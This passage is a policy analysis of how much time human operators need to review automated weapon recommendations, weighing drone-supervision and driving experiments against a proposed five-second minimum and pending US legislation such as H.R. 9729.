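| Cause of waiting | Easier session | Harder session |
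|---|---|---|
| Operator had not noticed the problem | 63% | 72% |
| Operator was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% |
| Operator was working on the problem | 32% | 17% |

Most of the waiting therefore came from lost awareness rather than slow decisions. For example, operators forgot about a drone circling its target or let one fly into a defended area. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however well the vehicles can fly themselves.

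The exact percentages depend on how the researchers sorted the delays. They counted a wait as lost awareness if the operator was not working on that drone and did not turn to it promptly after finishing with another. Some operators may have known about a problem and decided it could wait. The strong negative correlation between these waits and participants' scores (−0.89) is also partly a result of how both were measured, because a missed target both added to the waiting time and lowered the score.

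Adding decision aids to the display did not always reduce the waiting. One version of the software highlighted busy periods later in the mission and suggested ways to relieve them. In the harder session, people using it had the longest waits and the lowest scores. They kept trying to improve the whole schedule while drones needed immediate attention. Many of those who had a visual timeline also rarely looked at the map, and some sent drones through defended areas.

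### The time allowed for a veto

In another version of the software, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds of a warning. The three people who used it had the best scores and the shortest waits. However, headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list during the mission, and the operator had to keep the drones from attacking it. Participants destroyed eight such targets, seven in the harder session.

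In that session, the mistakes were more common when people did everything by hand and when the drones fired automatically than with the two versions in between. Only three people used each version, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that even 30 seconds may not be enough to prevent a wrongful attack. The operator had plenty of time to read the countdown, but also had to connect it with an earlier message about the target.

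Mitchell and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised four drones. The drones' software would act unless a person vetoed the action within a time limit. When the limit was shorter, people performed worse and reported a higher workload.

This is the most direct evidence here that operators need enough time to intervene, but the summary does not give the time limits Ruff and colleagues tested or the size of the effect, so it does not show how much time people need. Ruff and colleagues had also found that people usually carried out the proposed action themselves before the software could. The participants seem to have treated the countdown as a prompt to act, not as time to check whether the software was right. A longer limit might not improve checking if operators still approve the action at once.

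### Why these experiments don't yield a curve

To plot awareness against time, researchers have to give people several different amounts of time and measure what they know after each. The Delft team did both, but researchers in the military experiments did only one or neither.

| Experiment | Time limit or delay | Did the time to decide vary? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Smith | Positions 0 or 10 s old | No | Shots at friends and enemies |
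| Parasuraman and colleagues | 6 s to identify a target | No | Changes noticed, answers to questions |
| Vogl and colleagues | None for catching up after a handoff | No | Answers during freezes |
| Camacho and colleagues | 20 s to respond | No | Correct decisions, self-rated awareness |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 30 s to veto, in one version | No | Waits, scores, observers' ratings of awareness |
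| Ruff and colleagues | Several limits for a veto | Yes | Performance and workload |

It would be wrong to combine these results into one curve. A point at 6 seconds from one experiment and a point at 20 seconds from another would differ not only in time but also in the task, the participants and what counts as a correct answer. Even Ruff's experiment, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, would give a curve of performance rather than awareness, and the two are only weakly related.

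## Do driving studies support a five-second minimum for weapons?

Driving studies give some support to a minimum of several seconds, but they don't show that five is the right number. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed the five-second minimum in *Hands on the Trigger* in April 2026. The experiment behind the figure never tested five seconds, and it measured how long people watched, not how long they took to decide. The better reasons for having a minimum don't depend on the exact number.

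### What ARI proposes

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack itself. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. ARI's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying rockets and guided missiles within milliseconds.

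To show why time matters, ARI imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen shows 94% confidence that a hostile attack craft is closing on an aircraft carrier's escort group. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal came from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the computer was trained on boats of that type. Five seconds would let her read more of the screen, but answering either question would probably take longer.

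ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" for good judgement, because operators also need training, displays that explain the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. It would therefore be unfair to reject the five-second minimum just because some operators would still approve bad attacks.

More seriously, ARI doesn't make clear what happens when the five seconds are up. It says the rule would make the default semi-autonomous operation, in which a weapon waits for human approval. But it also describes the rule as a delay "before autonomous lethal engagement", which a weapon could satisfy by waiting five seconds and then firing unless somebody stopped it. As with Patriot's two modes, an operator's hesitation would delay the attack under the first version and let it go ahead under the second.

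A weapon that holds fire would be the closest equivalent to a car that stops itself when its driver doesn't respond, but holding fire can also lead to deaths if the threat is real.

### Testing the argument

ARI's reasoning has five steps:

1. In less than about three seconds, people can't build even minimal situation awareness.
2. Awareness keeps improving usefully until about seven seconds.
3. A delay of about ten seconds does harm.
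4. Drivers taking over from automation are a fair stand-in for weapon operators.
5. Five seconds is therefore a sound minimum.

**Three seconds as the lower limit.** *Hands on the Trigger* supports both the three-second and seven-second figures with one footnote, which cites the 2017 clip study by Lu, Coster and de Winter and the combat identification experiments by Bryant and Smith. Bryant and Smith didn't vary how long people had to decide, so both figures depend on the clip study.

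That study had no clips between one and three seconds long, so it can't establish a three-second minimum. The Stanford roadworks experiments are better evidence that very short warnings are dangerous, but drivers there had to steer as well as look.

The clip study only weakly supports the claim that situation awareness improves for up to seven seconds, since most measures improved only slightly between three and seven seconds and judgments of speed kept improving long after that.

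The Dutch experiment on hidden hazards supports ARI better than the study ARI cites, because drivers looked at many more of the hazards with six seconds' warning than with four. But even with six seconds they missed more than half, so the experiment gives little reason to think five seconds is enough.

ARI also describes where five seconds falls in two different ways. *Hands on the Trigger* puts it at the lower bound of the range in which human judgement is possible, while ARI's shorter piece puts it in the middle of the band. If the band runs from three to seven seconds, the second description is correct, but being in the middle is not a reason to choose a number, and the same argument would allow four or six.

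The ten-second upper limit rests on ARI's inference from combat identification research that waiting about that long has real drawbacks. However, the ten seconds in Bryant and Smith's experiment was the age of the positions on the map, not time spent thinking. If the display keeps updating, waiting may improve the operator's information, as it probably would have in the Tornado case.

Delay can still be harmful because the target keeps moving. In five seconds, a person walks about 7 metres, a boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres, and a missile at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres. So how long an operator can safely wait depends on the target. Without a general ten-second ceiling, ARI needs another reason to prefer five seconds to eight or ten.

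Most differences between driving and supervising a weapon suggest that weapon operators need more time than drivers. Driving studies may therefore suggest a rough minimum for operators, but they can't show how much more time would be enough.

### What the Patriot cases add

ARI also relies on the Tornado shootdown, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. It argues that an operator can't process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, so there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual modes. By that reasoning, five seconds would also be too short.

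ARI replies that a five-second minimum would not have solved the problem but "can make a fix possible". That is fair for crews who have something useful to check and can check it quickly, but the case doesn't show that five seconds would be enough for them. By the RAF inquiry's more reliable estimate, the crew had about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and they still fired.

The rule might not have applied, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and ARI would exempt time-critical defence against incoming munitions. An exemption that depends on the computer's classification of the target will fail when that classification is wrong. Congress could instead exempt only weapons, such as Trophy, whose range is too short to endanger passing aircraft. Patriot crews would then need a waiver before using the fully automatic mode against ballistic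 missiles.

### Five seconds has to cover the decision too

ARI takes its three- and seven-second figures from viewing times, but its five-second decision window would also have to cover deciding and responding.

The table assumes that a weapon operator takes 2.06 seconds to choose, as in Lu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, and 0.7 seconds to look up from another task, as drivers do.

| | Operator already watching | Operator has to look up |
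|---|---|---|
| Viewing time within a 5 s window | 2.9 s | 2.2 s |
| Window needed for 3 s of viewing | 5.1 s | 5.8 s |
| Window needed for 7 s of viewing | 9.1 s | 9.8 s |

In both cases, five seconds leaves less viewing time than the three seconds ARI considers the minimum. The shortfall could be smaller because people often start deciding while they are still looking, and pressing "approve" or "veto" may be quicker than choosing among four manoeuvres. It could also be larger if the operator has to call up more data or ask a colleague.

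The operator also has less time for each target when recommendations arrive together. If three appear at once, the five-second minimum ends for all of them at the same moment, leaving the operator less than 1.7 seconds for each. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee review time for each target, not just a pause before each attack.

### The case for setting a minimum anyway

The evidence doesn't support five seconds in particular, but that isn't a reason for Congress to set no minimum. Without one, the time allowed for operators to step in could become too short for anyone to react. New systems are already entering service, so Congress may also have to decide before anyone has measured how quickly weapon operators build awareness. If operators generally need longer than drivers, this uncertainty is a reason to set the minimum higher.

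ARI also argues that, under its proposal, anyone who wanted a weapon to attack without a human decision would have to justify the exception. This reason hardly depends on the number of seconds, because a minimum of four or eight would shift the burden of proof in the same way, provided the law also required approval.

A fixed time is also easy to check. A weapon's log can show whether five seconds passed, whereas two officers may disagree about whether an operator used appropriate judgement. But the log would look the same if the operator spent those seconds looking elsewhere.

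Crews and commanders might treat the minimum as the normal time for a decision. ARI stresses that it would be "a floor, not a ceiling", and that commanders could require more time where many civilians are present or the target is hard to identify. But a commander under pressure to attack quickly has little reason to require more time.

To choose a minimum properly, Congress would need to know how many mistakes each extra second prevents and how many legitimate attacks it spoils. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If a five-second window lets operators catch 10 of the wrong ones, but 1% of the 950 correct targets escape or strike first, the window prevents 10 wrongful attacks and spoils about 10 legitimate ones. If only 0.1% do, it spoils about one.

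These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Driving studies provide limited evidence about how many mistakes more time might prevent, but none about how many targets would escape.

### More time doesn't make people question the machine

Operators given extra time may wait rather than check. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) discusses reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza from October 2023. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, often approving it with little real review, although the system had a reported error rate of 10%.

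Twenty seconds is four times ARI's minimum. The reports don't come from a controlled experiment, so they don't show what the same operators would have done with two seconds or two minutes. The number of targets and the permissive rules for attacking them may have mattered more than the time per target. Still, if operators approve nearly everything, about one approved target in ten will be wrong no matter how long they take.

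Another approach is to require a check instead of a pause. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes displays that make operators think before they can approve an attack. For example, an operator might first have to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near the target. The check would last until that information arrived, which might take four seconds or four minutes.

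A required check fits the Tornado case better than a timer does, because the crew lacked information from outside the battery. Operators could still learn to click through the check out of habit. Adding a minimum time would make that harder but would not prevent it.

### The cost in speed

ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would put the United States at a disadvantage against opponents whose weapons attack at machine speed. But it argues that US forces already work with delays in communications and data processing, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

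Neither reply shows that another five seconds would be only a minor disadvantage. If the mandatory pause were added to existing delays, the total would be longer. If some supervisors now have only two or three seconds, the rule would slow their systems unless an exemption or waiver applied. The disadvantage would probably be small against a parked vehicle but large in a fight between drone swarms.

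According to the Lieber Institute, US representatives at talks in Geneva in March 2026 again opposed any single threshold for human control, because it may not suit the mission or the weapon's capabilities. A defence against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition that circles over a city looking for targets.

This is a good argument against applying five seconds to everything, but ARI's waivers and exemptions already address part of it. Mako and Al-Thani are broadly sympathetic to the flexibility of the US approach, but they also think its future depends on stronger safeguards, including "minimum review protocols".

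### Deciding before the final seconds

The most fundamental objection is that the final seconds may be the wrong time for human judgement. Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue this in *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, July 2026). They were responding to a bill in Congress, not to ARI, but their argument applies to both.

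Wesley and Poynton imagine a commander who allows a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. The commander sets the boundaries, the types of target, how confident the system must be and when it must abort. They ask what is gained by also requiring somebody to click "approve" at the last moment, perhaps after 18 hours awake and under fire.

They support this with a comparison from another retired general, John Murray. A tank gunner who correctly identified friend and foe on 80% of flash cards could count as ready for battle, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 80% was a passing score, not an average, and the algorithms took different tests. Neither figure measures how often people or machines make mistakes in combat.

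Even if we accept both figures, a human check could be valuable. Suppose that 12 of a machine's 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. A person who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, would stop about 10 of the 12 wrongful attacks but also block about 198 of the 988 correct ones. The check would be worthwhile only if a wrongful attack were at least 20 times as bad as a missed target. A person with strong automation bias would stop few attacks, whether wrongful or correct.

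Limits set in advance have a different weakness because they depend on the machine recognizing which targets fall within them. If a commander restricts a weapon to armoured vehicles, it could still attack a bus that it mistakes for one. ARI reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyse images, was first trained on data from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the system was of little use for tracking refugees there until its developers added images of Ukraine.

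Limits set in advance and last-second checks prevent different mistakes. A boundary can keep a weapon away from a town however fast the fighting moves, while a person watching may notice that civilians have entered an area that was empty an hour earlier. Wesley and Poynton partly accept this, since they want the strongest requirements for direct human review when weapons operate in populated areas or select people as targets, and would allow more autonomy against clearly defined equipment elsewhere. A minimum decision time would make most sense for the attacks they think people should review directly.

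### Existing policy and the bills before Congress

Current US policy sets no minimum time. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapon designs that let the people in command and at the controls apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires realistic testing, adequate training and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), controls and displays that are "readily understandable to trained operators".

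These requirements cover much of what ARI says operators need besides time. But ARI argues that the directive is so vague that a crew could comply by approving a recommendation they had only scanned. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

The 2023 version may no longer be current. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a hasty revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgement.

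The bill that Wesley and Poynton discuss, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), would add legal duties to the directive. The Pentagon would have to name the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For the first five years, a person would also have to verify every target with a source not generated exclusively by AI.

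Because of the word "or", oversight alone might satisfy the bill even if nobody approved the individual attack. The requirement to verify targets is stronger and comes close to Holland Michel's proposal. It gives the operator something specific to do, and the time needed would depend on the check.

However, the bill exempts US missile defence systems, and the exemption appears to cover Patriot even when it fires at aircraft. If so, the bill would not have applied to either of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

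| | ARI's proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | H.R. 9729 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Time for a human decision | Appropriate human judgement, training and testing | Human oversight or approval, plus a non-AI check of targets for five years |
| Minimum time | 5 seconds | None | None |
| Defence against incoming weapons | Exempt if time-critical | Less human input may be appropriate | Exempt |
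| Status | Proposal by an advocacy group | Pentagon policy, with an update due in September 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

The bill's sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 16 July, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Congress could also act through the yearly defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, completed in June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control, but the Association's account mentions no minimum time. Also in June, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation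 (ARI) and two other advocates wrote to Congress about the bill. In the passage ARI published, they asked for "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" but gave no number of seconds.

Both bills could help Congress choose a minimum time later. H.R. 9729 would require the Pentagon to report how much its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would help show the drawbacks of human checks. The Senate committee's draft would create a record of weapon failures and near misses. That record could show what went wrong and, if it included the timing of each decision, whether a few more seconds might have helped.

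The final defence bill was still unsettled in December 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that the House and Senate both released versions on 8 December.
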